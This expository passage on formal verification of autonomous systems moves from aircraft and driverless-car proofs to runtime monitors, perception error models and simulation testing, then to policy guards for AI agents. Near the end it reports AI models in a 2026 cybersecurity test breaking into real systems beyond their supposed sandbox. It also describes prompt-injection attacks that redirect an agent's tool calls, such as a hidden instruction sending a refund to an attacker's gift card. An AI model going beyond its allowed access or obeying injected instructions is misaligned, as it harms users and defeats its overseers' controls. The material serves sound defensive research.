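For example, suppose two aircraft approach at the same height and one receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If it accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, it gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe only if the aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the minimum time rises to 10.6 seconds.

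The researchers then compared these safe regions with the actual table. In some situations, the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that the theorem did not support. Developers could investigate these cases without verifying the optimisation that produced the table.

The original theorem assumed that the other aircraft continued in a straight line and that the pilot followed the advice. Both assumptions are more plausible in the air than on a city street, because aircraft are far apart, turn slowly and usually follow controllers' instructions. But if the other pilot also climbs, the calculation above no longer applies.

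### Turning the model into a monitor

A hybrid-system theorem applies to a real car only while the car behaves like the model. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, generates a runtime monitor that checks this. The monitor compares measurements from before and after a round of the control loop to check whether the model could have moved from the first state to the second. If it could, the theorem covers the new state too, because the theorem is that every state the model can reach from a safe start is safe.

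Solving differential equations in a moving car could take too long, so ModelPlex uses the theorem prover to convert the model into arithmetic beforehand. The car then only has to insert the measured numbers. ModelPlex provides two kinds of check. A controller monitor tests whether the model permits the program's action, such as accelerating only when the obstacle is more than 71 metres away. A model monitor tests whether the physical world responded as the equations predict.

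Suppose the car in that example brakes from 20 m/s. According to the model, it loses between 4 and 6 m/s every second, so after 0.1 seconds its speed must be between 19.4 and 19.6 m/s. On ice it might still be travelling at 19.9 m/s. The monitor would detect the difference at once, even though the car has no sensor for ice.

The alarm could still come too late. A car that loses only 1 m/s every second needs 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor correctly detects this weak braking only when the obstacle is 50 metres away, the car will hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

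Fulton and Platzer use the monitors to restrict a controller that learns by trial and error. While the model fits, the controller may choose only actions that the proof allows. When the model stops fitting, the original algorithm lets the controller choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. A refined version rewards the controller for making the world match the model again. In experiments this quickly returned the system to conditions that the proof covered, but there is no guarantee that it always will.

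### Switching to a verified backup

Another option is to hand control to a simpler program when something goes wrong. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, an arrangement that let engineers upgrade a control system while it was running. A complex controller, which needs no proof, normally operates the system. A switch transfers control to a simple, verified controller before the complex one can cause harm.

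The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. In the car and obstacle example, braking is the backup, and the 71-metre rule determines when to use it. If the switch waited until a collision was imminent, the backup would be useless even though its proof was correct. An overly cautious switch would keep taking control from a system that was driving well.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses a similar pattern with several layers of backup. Each part of the driving software proposes both a normal path and a fail-safe one. One verifier checks that the normal path is physically possible and obeys traffic rules, and another checks that the fail-safe path avoids every place that others could occupy in the worst case. If a proposal fails, the software tries the next layer.

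All these designs need a safe state that the backup can reach. For a car, that state is usually a standstill, but stopping on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane is not safe. Pek's verifier therefore never planned to stop inside the junction during the left turn. Waymo's waiting cars added to the congestion during the San Francisco power cut. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land.

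The backup also has to be ready in time. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) reviews shields and similar safeguards for learning systems. If the environment is partly unknown, nobody can compute all the corrections in advance. Könighofer's group developed a method that computes them during operation, but this has no upper time limit, so the method is suitable only where the system can pause without causing harm.

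A backup controller may also share the main controller's weaknesses. If both use the same estimate of what is on the road and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither will avoid the pedestrian. Simplex protects against bad decisions, but protecting against a bad estimate requires separate sensors or perception software.

### Declaring where the car may drive

The broadest assumption in these proofs is the car's operational design domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to state the limits of this domain, including geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the car may meet.

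A single domain can cover very different conditions, and a proof for the worst of them would make the car unusable in the best. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing it into many small domains with separate proofs. They calculated following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with braking as a fraction of g:

| Rear car's braking | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at 0.7 to 1 g | Front car may stop dead |
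|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 621 m | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 26 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 to 1 g | 2 m | 41 m | 72 m |

The car would move between these domains as conditions changed. Each proof is exact, and the uncertainty lies in whether the car has chosen the right domain. Koopman and colleagues admit that this might seem like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but they argue that it makes the uncertainty more manageable. The car can use evidence that a braking formula would not include. It might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. It could also test its brakes occasionally, which might reveal a slippery road before an emergency.

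While driving, a driverless car must judge whether it is still inside its domain, with help from maps, weather reports and perhaps remote staff. The check is easy for a boundary on a map and much harder for rain, ice or a temporary road closure. It can fail for the same reasons as the rest of the car's perception. Koopman and colleagues recommend that a car forced out of its domain drive defensively, usually by stopping.

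Regulators examine the manufacturer's evidence before and after the car goes into service. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and run a safety management system. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, they must support their claims with simulation, track tests and road trials. The draft that Sidley describes also requires them to monitor their cars in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and update their list of hazards with what they learn.

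The draft's general requirements for driving performance are qualitative, so they would not supply the braking limits and response times that Mobileye wanted regulators to set. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the adopted rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

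The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars differently. One is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The United States endorsed the new framework, but this does not change US law until the government adopts its own rules. In the meantime, NHTSA deals with many safety defects through recalls, while states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

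California's permit rules have required manufacturers to name the operational design domain and certify that their cars cannot drive autonomously outside it. Waymo's construction-zone incidents happened inside the domain, which included freeways. The state's freeway ban removed freeways from the domain, and a car can check that boundary with a map.

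## Probabilistic environment models and simulated scenarios

A proof that assumes limits on other people's behaviour doesn't show how often they will exceed those limits. Engineers can instead give up certainty and calculate the probability of failure. If a proof has to cover everything other drivers could do, every controller fails verification, because a driver could ram a parked car. In a probabilistic model, such drivers add only a little to the probability of a crash, and engineers can compare the total with a target.

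A probabilistic environment model needs more information than a nondeterministic one because someone has to supply the probabilities. A wrong probability can make the calculated risk too low or too high.

### Chance and free choice in one model

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines the two kinds of model. Each state offers a free choice between actions, with no probabilities attached. The next state is then random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. An MDP without free choices is a Markov chain.

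Suppose a car's detector gets four frames to notice a pedestrian who steps out early, but only two if the pedestrian steps out late. It detects the pedestrian in 90% of frames, independently each time. The probability of missing the pedestrian in every frame is therefore 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, for an early step and 0.1², or 1 in 100, for a late one. The engineer can guarantee a risk of at most 1% without knowing how often pedestrians step out late. If data show that only one pedestrian in ten does so, the estimated risk falls to about 0.11%, but this estimate depends on the quality of the data.

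A scheduler is a rule that settles all the free choices. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of failure over all schedulers.

The probabilities may also be uncertain. An interval MDP gives a range for each one, and the model checker assumes the worst values in the ranges as well as the worst choices. If engineers know only that the detector works in 85% to 95% of frames, the guaranteed limit rises from 1% to 0.15², or 2.25%.

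### Replacing the camera with a table of error rates

To use such a model for a car or plane that steers by camera, engineers need probabilities for what its neural network will report. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, obtained them for TaxiNet, the network that estimates a plane's position on a taxiway. They ran it on 11,108 images for which they knew the correct answer and counted its mistakes. For the plane's heading, the results were:

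| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covers the distance from the centre line. Together, the two tables replace the camera, the network and everything that affects the images. Adding a controller and a simple model of the plane's movement turns the loop into a Markov chain whose size does not depend on the size of the network.

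The first two steps are easy to work out by hand. Suppose the plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With the published rates, the controller correctly goes straight 61% of the time, turns right by mistake 27% of the time and turns left by mistake 12% of the time. After a mistaken right turn, there is a 3.7% chance that further errors make the plane turn right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The probability of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

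The calculation assumes that the images are a fair sample of what the plane will see and that this does not change over time. The zero in the table records that TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but they left out mistakes that had not occurred in the data, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

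They also tested a check that uses the network's internal activity to recognise images it is likely to get wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network got the heading right 76% of the time, compared with 70% overall. If an image fails, the system takes another, and in their model it gives up after ten failures in a row. If failures were independent, this would happen about three times in 100 million. But images taken moments apart are similar, so glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next.

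### What happens when fog is missing from the model

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5% of frames in clear air and in 50% of frames in fog. There is fog 1% of the time, and five misses in a row cause a crash. The average miss rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50%, or 5.45%. The probability of missing the obstacle in five consecutive frames depends heavily on how the model treats the fog:

| Treatment of fog | Calculation | Probability of five misses |
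|---|---|---|
| Left out, with every frame independent at the average rate | 0.0545⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Present 1% of the time, for all five frames | 0.99 × 0.05⁵ + 0.01 × 0.5⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A free choice by the environment | 0.5⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻² |

Leaving fog out of the model makes the risk look about 650 times smaller than it is. The error comes from treating the frames as independent, when fog that affects one frame will also affect the next four. Collecting more images would not fix this, because the average miss rate is already correct. Treating fog as a free choice in the model avoids estimating how often it occurs, but someone still has to know that fog matters.

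Engineers could notice a problem without considering fog if they tested the detector on video instead of separate images. After one miss, the next frame would also be a miss 9.1% of the time, well above the average miss rate. But a model that uses only whether the previous frame was a miss would still give a probability of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 80 times too low.

### One table for each condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which lets conditions change during a run, deals with this problem by using a separate error table for each condition. It divides TaxiNet's images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. In dark images where the plane was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network reported a heading to the left more often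 than the correct heading.

The researchers then calculated the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway or turn too far during two periods of 20 steps each. For comparison, they also used a single table for all the images, which amounts to choosing the lighting afresh at every step. The figures are worst cases over starting positions in which the plane has at least a 90% chance of being where the column heading says:

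| Lighting | Starts on the centre line, pointing straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

For a plane that starts on the centre line, the single table makes bright conditions look ten times more dangerous than they are and makes darkness look much safer than it is. An airport could use the separate results to allow the system only in daylight.

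The second case was a simulated model racing car that senses the track with lidar, and the conditions were straight sections, left turns and right turns. From a good starting position, the car had no failures on four straight sections, but its probability of failure was 7% on four right turns and 34% on four left turns. The designers could therefore accept a clockwise circuit but would have to improve the car before it drove counterclockwise.

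The method calculates the effect of each condition once and then combines the results by matrix multiplication. For TaxiNet, these calculations took 80 seconds, after which longer sequences added almost no time. Calculating 64 bright periods directly in PRISM took 482 seconds.

If nobody knows the order of the conditions, a further rule gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. For suitable starting positions, the limit for any mixture of k bright and dark periods is 1 − 0.694ᵏ. That is 52% for two periods and 84% for five, so the rule is of little use for a system this unreliable. For the racing car on straight track, the limit is zero for any distance.

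The researchers advise caution about the high failure rates because their models of the plane and car are simplified. The modeled lighting also switches abruptly from bright to dark, whereas dusk is gradual. The number of tables grows quickly when conditions combine. Ten conditions, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, and each combination would need its own images.

### Allowing for limited data

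Dividing the data into smaller groups leaves fewer images for estimating each error rate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore use interval MDPs. In their example, a car approaches an obstacle and brakes when its detector picks up the obstacle. In one version, they gave the detector a known success rate that rises from 18% at 50 metres to 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres.

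A model checker needs a finite number of distances, so the model groups them. If one group runs from 30 to 40 metres, a single success rate of about 50% hides a change from 62% at the near end to 38% at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues widen each rate into an interval, first to allow for the limited number of images and then for this change within the group. To be 95% confident in all 20 groups together, they need 99.75% confidence in each.

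For a car starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, the calculated range always included the safety rate observed in simulation. Without the second widening, the range included that rate only when the groups were very narrow. A model with single error rates and no intervals could make the car look safer than it was. The guarantee still depends on a fitted curve that estimates how much the detector's performance changes within each group.

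These intervals apply to the place where the engineers collected the data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, added a way to check whether they hold in a new environment. Engineers collect data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The guarantee has two parts: a probability that the system is safe if the model fits the new environment, and a probability that the model fits. Wider intervals are more likely to fit a new environment, but they lower the probability of safety that the model checker can guarantee.

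One test used a simulated robot that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The probability that the model fit the data was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment, and zero for ten data sets in which the researchers had shifted the estimates. However, even the smallest of these shifts had cut the robot's success rate from 100% to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they were not certain whether the model should still fit. The overall score is also a median over all the robot's positions, so the model could fit badly in nearly half of them without affecting the score.

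The robot succeeded every time in the original environment, but the model checker could guarantee only a 58% success rate. Both of the paper's examples are small, and Peper and colleagues name model size as the main obstacle to larger examples.

### Describing scenarios in Scenic and searching them with VerifAI

Complete driving software is far too large for these calculations, but engineers can run it in a simulator and search for failures, a method called falsification. This method treats the software as a black box, so it needs only the inputs and outputs. However, someone must first describe the possible inputs with a finite set of parameters, as Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024).

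Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, is designed for this. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes and how likely each one is. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, print a program for testing TaxiNet that is only 16 lines long. In words, it reads:

- The time is between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.
- It rains a third of the time, at between 25% and 100% of full intensity. When it rains, the clouds are one of three types, and otherwise they are one of six.
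- The plane is up to 8 metres to either side of the centre line and up to 2,000 metres down the runway, and it points up to 30 degrees to the left or right.

Every value within each range is equally likely. The program links rain to clouds so that the simulator never produces rain from a clear sky. Skid marks on the runway can also mislead TaxiNet. An engineer could add them with one more line, but would do so only if they knew or suspected that skid marks were a problem.

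VerifAI, a toolkit from the same group, searches these scenes for failures:

1. It picks a value for each parameter.
2. The simulator runs the complete system in the resulting scene.
3. A monitor checks the specification and gives a score for how close the system came to violating it, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian minus the required distance.
4. VerifAI stores the scene and its score in a table and picks the next scene. It can spread its choices evenly or use earlier scores to concentrate on scenes that are likely to fail.

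Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) tried this in *VERIFAI* on a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. The search could vary the position of every object, the moving car's speed and reaction time, and the broken-down car's colour. In the simulations, the moving car's neural network could not detect the cones when the broken-down car was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. The researchers had to make colour a parameter for the search to find this failure, but did not need to suspect orange beforehand. An average error rate would have hidden the failure, because the orange car, like fog, stays in view from one frame to the next.

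They also recreated an accident that happened in Tempe in 2017, a year before the fatal one. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden an autonomous car from a driver turning left across its path. By varying the cars' starting positions, the researchers could work out how much warning a "smart intersection" would have to give for the autonomous car to brake in time.

### Simulation compared with a test track

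A failure in a simulator may be spurious, since the simulator is a model. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked how often simulated results recur with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in Concord, California, and used it to test Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program, in a scenario where the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly.

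The scenario had three parameters. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres, and then paused for 1 to 3 seconds. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and 2% of them violated it. The researchers then chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform:

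| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked at first, but then crept forward while the dummy paused, and hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, Apollo repeatedly switched between giving way and not giving way, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

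Simulation was useful for choosing tests. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, so they could not have tried 1,294 cases there. Most cases chosen at random would probably have been uneventful.

The simulator was much less accurate about individual runs. In the one case that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in reality. Five track runs of another case gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand. When the researchers re-simulated four of the track runs with the measured timings, the car's path still differed from the real one by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

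The sample is also small. Of the 15 runs that simulation had classed as safe, 14 were safe on the track. Even if these were independent random trials, the true rate of unsafe runs could be anywhere from under 1% to 32%. The 2% failure rate in simulation is also not an estimate of how often the car would endanger a pedestrian on a real street, because it depends on the ranges the researchers chose for the three parameters.

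### What a search without failures can show

Falsification can establish that a system fails in a particular simulated scene. If engineers reproduce the failure on a track, they also know it is real. A search that finds no failures proves much less, since the system might still fail in a scene the search didn't try.

If n independent random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tests put it below about 0.1%. This bound applies only to the simulator, for scenes drawn with the probabilities in the program. If the program never generates fog, even a million clean tests give no information about failures in fog. A search that concentrates on scenes likely to cause failures finds them faster, but the 3/n rule no longer applies.

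### Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Driverless fleets provide evidence that needs no model of the environment, because the cars drive on real streets, where they encounter fog, orange cars and conditions nobody thought to model. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

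An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The percentages are not directly comparable, because the two analyses cover different distances and kinds of crash.

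The crash counts are much stronger evidence about overall safety than any simulation or proof described so far. They include every failure of perception, planning and hardware that led to a crash, while no proof covers a whole car in city traffic. However, comparing them with human driving requires a fair estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads.

An average can also hide a dangerous condition, as it did in the fog example. The institute's overall result did not hold in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). The crash figures also leave out Waymo's incidents in closed freeway lanes, because the cars hit nothing.

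To show with 95% confidence that a certain kind of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one, which is more than Waymo has driven in total. The software changes many times over such a distance, and each new version may fail in ways that the old ones did not. Engineers can test a new version in simulation before it reaches the road, but they can collect crash statistics for it only after it has driven on public roads.

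## AI agents and proposals to verify general AI

An AI agent acts by calling software tools, so its interface to its environment is easier to define than that of a driverless car, which steers and brakes on a street. The agent is a language model, and its tools are functions such as "cancel booking" or "send email". Each call has a name and arguments of fixed types, so an engineer can list every kind of call the agent can make. A program between the model and its tools can also inspect each call before it runs.

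An AI agent's list of tools describes the form of the calls but not their effects. A refund changes one record in a company's database, but a shell command can run any program, and an email can lead its reader to do almost anything.

Many tools also don't enforce their owners' rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks in which a tool will cancel a non-refundable booking as long as the arguments are well formed. The rule against this exists only in a document the model is supposed to follow. In *NOMOS*, Yu (2026) tested an undefended agent with 26 billion parameters and found that 36.8% of its calls that changed data violated the written policy, even on a lenient reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm.

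### Checking each call against a policy

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 check every call an AI agent makes against a formal policy and block those it does not allow. The proof for such a guard needs no assumptions about the language model, just as a cache coherence proof needs none about the programs running on the cores. Blocking a call is similar to a cache making its core wait.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their policies in Lean. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guard decides as follows:

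allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (every check ran without error)

Only the rules that apply to the call affect the decision. The last condition deals with missing data. If a rule forbids cancelling a flight that has departed, and the departure time is missing from the database, LEANGUARD denies the cancellation. A carelessly written program might treat "has departed" as false and allow it.

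Rules can also refer to the past, requiring that something held at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since some event. For example, a rule can require an agent to look up an order before changing that same order. The guard records each permitted call before the tool runs, so if a refund goes through but the reply gets lost, the agent cannot send the refund again.

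In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the text a tool returns. Without LEANGUARD, the agent follows the instruction and puts the price difference on the attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the tool call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. It takes these facts from the company's records, so an attacker cannot get past this check by writing that the customer has agreed.

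Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of a policy separately, in temporal logic, and prove that the guard allows a call exactly when the policy allows it under that definition. Lean checks this proof once, when it builds the policy, so the guard need not prove anything during a conversation. The result carries over to the agent's actions, assuming that the code that reads the company's records reports them accurately and that every call that matters passes through the guard.

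An assumption that an agent has no other way to act can be false without anyone noticing. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, AI models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. A safety proof that assumed isolation would not have covered those tests.

### What the guard prevented and what it cost

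Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. One benchmark simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and its policies needed 45 rules for 43 tools. The other, DTap, contains attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools, either directly, through a malicious instruction in the request, or indirectly, through one hidden in material the agent reads. When the guard blocked a call, it returned a message identifying the failed rule and suggesting what the agent could do about it.

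| Measure | No guard | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Customer service: runs with a violation, according to an AI judge | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In the customer-service tests, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and the guarded agents carried out none. The theorem already implies the result for the guarded agents, so that result mainly shows that the software around the proof worked. The judge's verdicts are more informative about the policy itself, because the judge compared each run with the full written rules. When Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 runs the judge still flagged, they found mistakes by the judge, rules missing from the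 formal policy, and records of customer consent that the system had generated wrongly.

Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks on DTap because the policy was very strict, letting them read data but not change it. This blocked attacks that needed to change something, but also legitimate requests to book a trip or place a trade. The telephone company's ordinary tasks rarely involve changes, and agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard. There, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall figures therefore overstate how well a policy that allowed useful changes would protect against attacks.

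LEANGUARD cannot block harm caused by what an agent says. Attacks that work through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without the guard. Five kinds of direct attack on medical agents, including manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring an allergy, still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time. A rule can specify who may receive a message, but whether advice hurts a patient depends on medicine and on what the patient does next.

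The guard also has no model of what a general shell command does, so it blocks such commands. Calls to tools of this kind made up 13% of those it stopped in the DTap attacks. Blocking them is safe and keeps the interface well defined, but it removes the tools that make agents most useful to programmers.

Lean can sometimes find a permitted version of a forbidden call. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend another 70, Lean can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on the recorded denials after the tests. Of 252 calls with unacceptable argument values, it found a permitted version of 88, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows only that the policy permits the new call, which may not be what the customer wants.

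### Translating policies and filling in their inputs

The written rules must first be translated into formal ones. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use one language model to draft rules in the policy language Cedar and another to criticise them. On a benchmark for medical agents, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier rules written by hand. However, a proof about the formal rules cannot reveal a mistake in their translation from the written policy.

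Some policies depend on where information came from. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks how events depend on one another, including across several agents. A rule could then forbid an agent from emailing anything derived from a confidential file, even if another agent summarised the file first. A rule applied to each call separately would miss such an email because it contains none of the original text.

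The guard also needs facts to apply its rules to. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the policy code but uses a language model to extract the code's inputs from the agent's data. If the model wrongly labels a user as an administrator, the verified code will apply the policy correctly to a false input and reach the wrong decision. A car has the same weakness when its verified controller relies on an unverified perception component.

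### Guaranteed Safe AI

Enforcing a rule such as "never cause serious harm" requires predicting the effects of each action, whereas a policy on tool calls can require that a customer has confirmed a refund without any such prediction. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes making these predictions for AI in general. Seshia and Wing are among the co-authors, and the proposal has the same structure as S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. It requires a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier approves its outputs before they take effect.

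Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, which nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
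| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The cache proofs come close to level 5 because their specification concerns only the caches. A car could not reach level 5 if its specification ruled out every collision. One system may combine levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker model of society.

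The other two components have similar scales. Specifications range from none to one that captures everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from none, through testing, to a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs at least a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked.

### How the proposal deals with unknown effects

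The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and having the verifier check all of them. As on the street, the engineer then has to decide how much behaviour to include.

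The calculation can also allow for the chance that the world model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula doesn't provide a value for ε, and an engineer who has forgotten an important variable will probably set it too low.

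Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend verifying the AI for short periods and checking during operation whether the world still matches the model. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system takes over. As in a car, the backup needs early warning.

Proponents of verifying general AI give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. The second is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third is that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too.

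This last argument is the weakest of the three. A plan can succeed even if the planner ignores most of its side effects, but a safety proof has to cover those side effects. An AI could also do a great deal of damage by accident, without an accurate model of anything.

### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. In their view, physical, digital and social systems can all be "precisely modeled as formal systems".

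One proposal for verifying general AI would require computers, laboratories and factories to check proofs before they act. For example, suppose a terrorist group tries to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design program would not produce anything it could not prove safe for humans. The processors would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety too. As with today's AI-written proofs, nobody would need to trust the AI that produced the proofs.

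Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI systems running on this hardware would mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary programs with proofs attached.

They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A proof can only show that something is impossible in the model, and even this simple requirement does not rule out every break-in. An attacker who works out a secret key by timing the computer has valid credentials when logging in, so the break-in satisfies the specification.

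### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong proofs about AI in the physical world are unrealistic in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the lander's software for bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80% of that risk.

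His main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring a body in enough detail to start the simulation would also be a huge task. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes of data.

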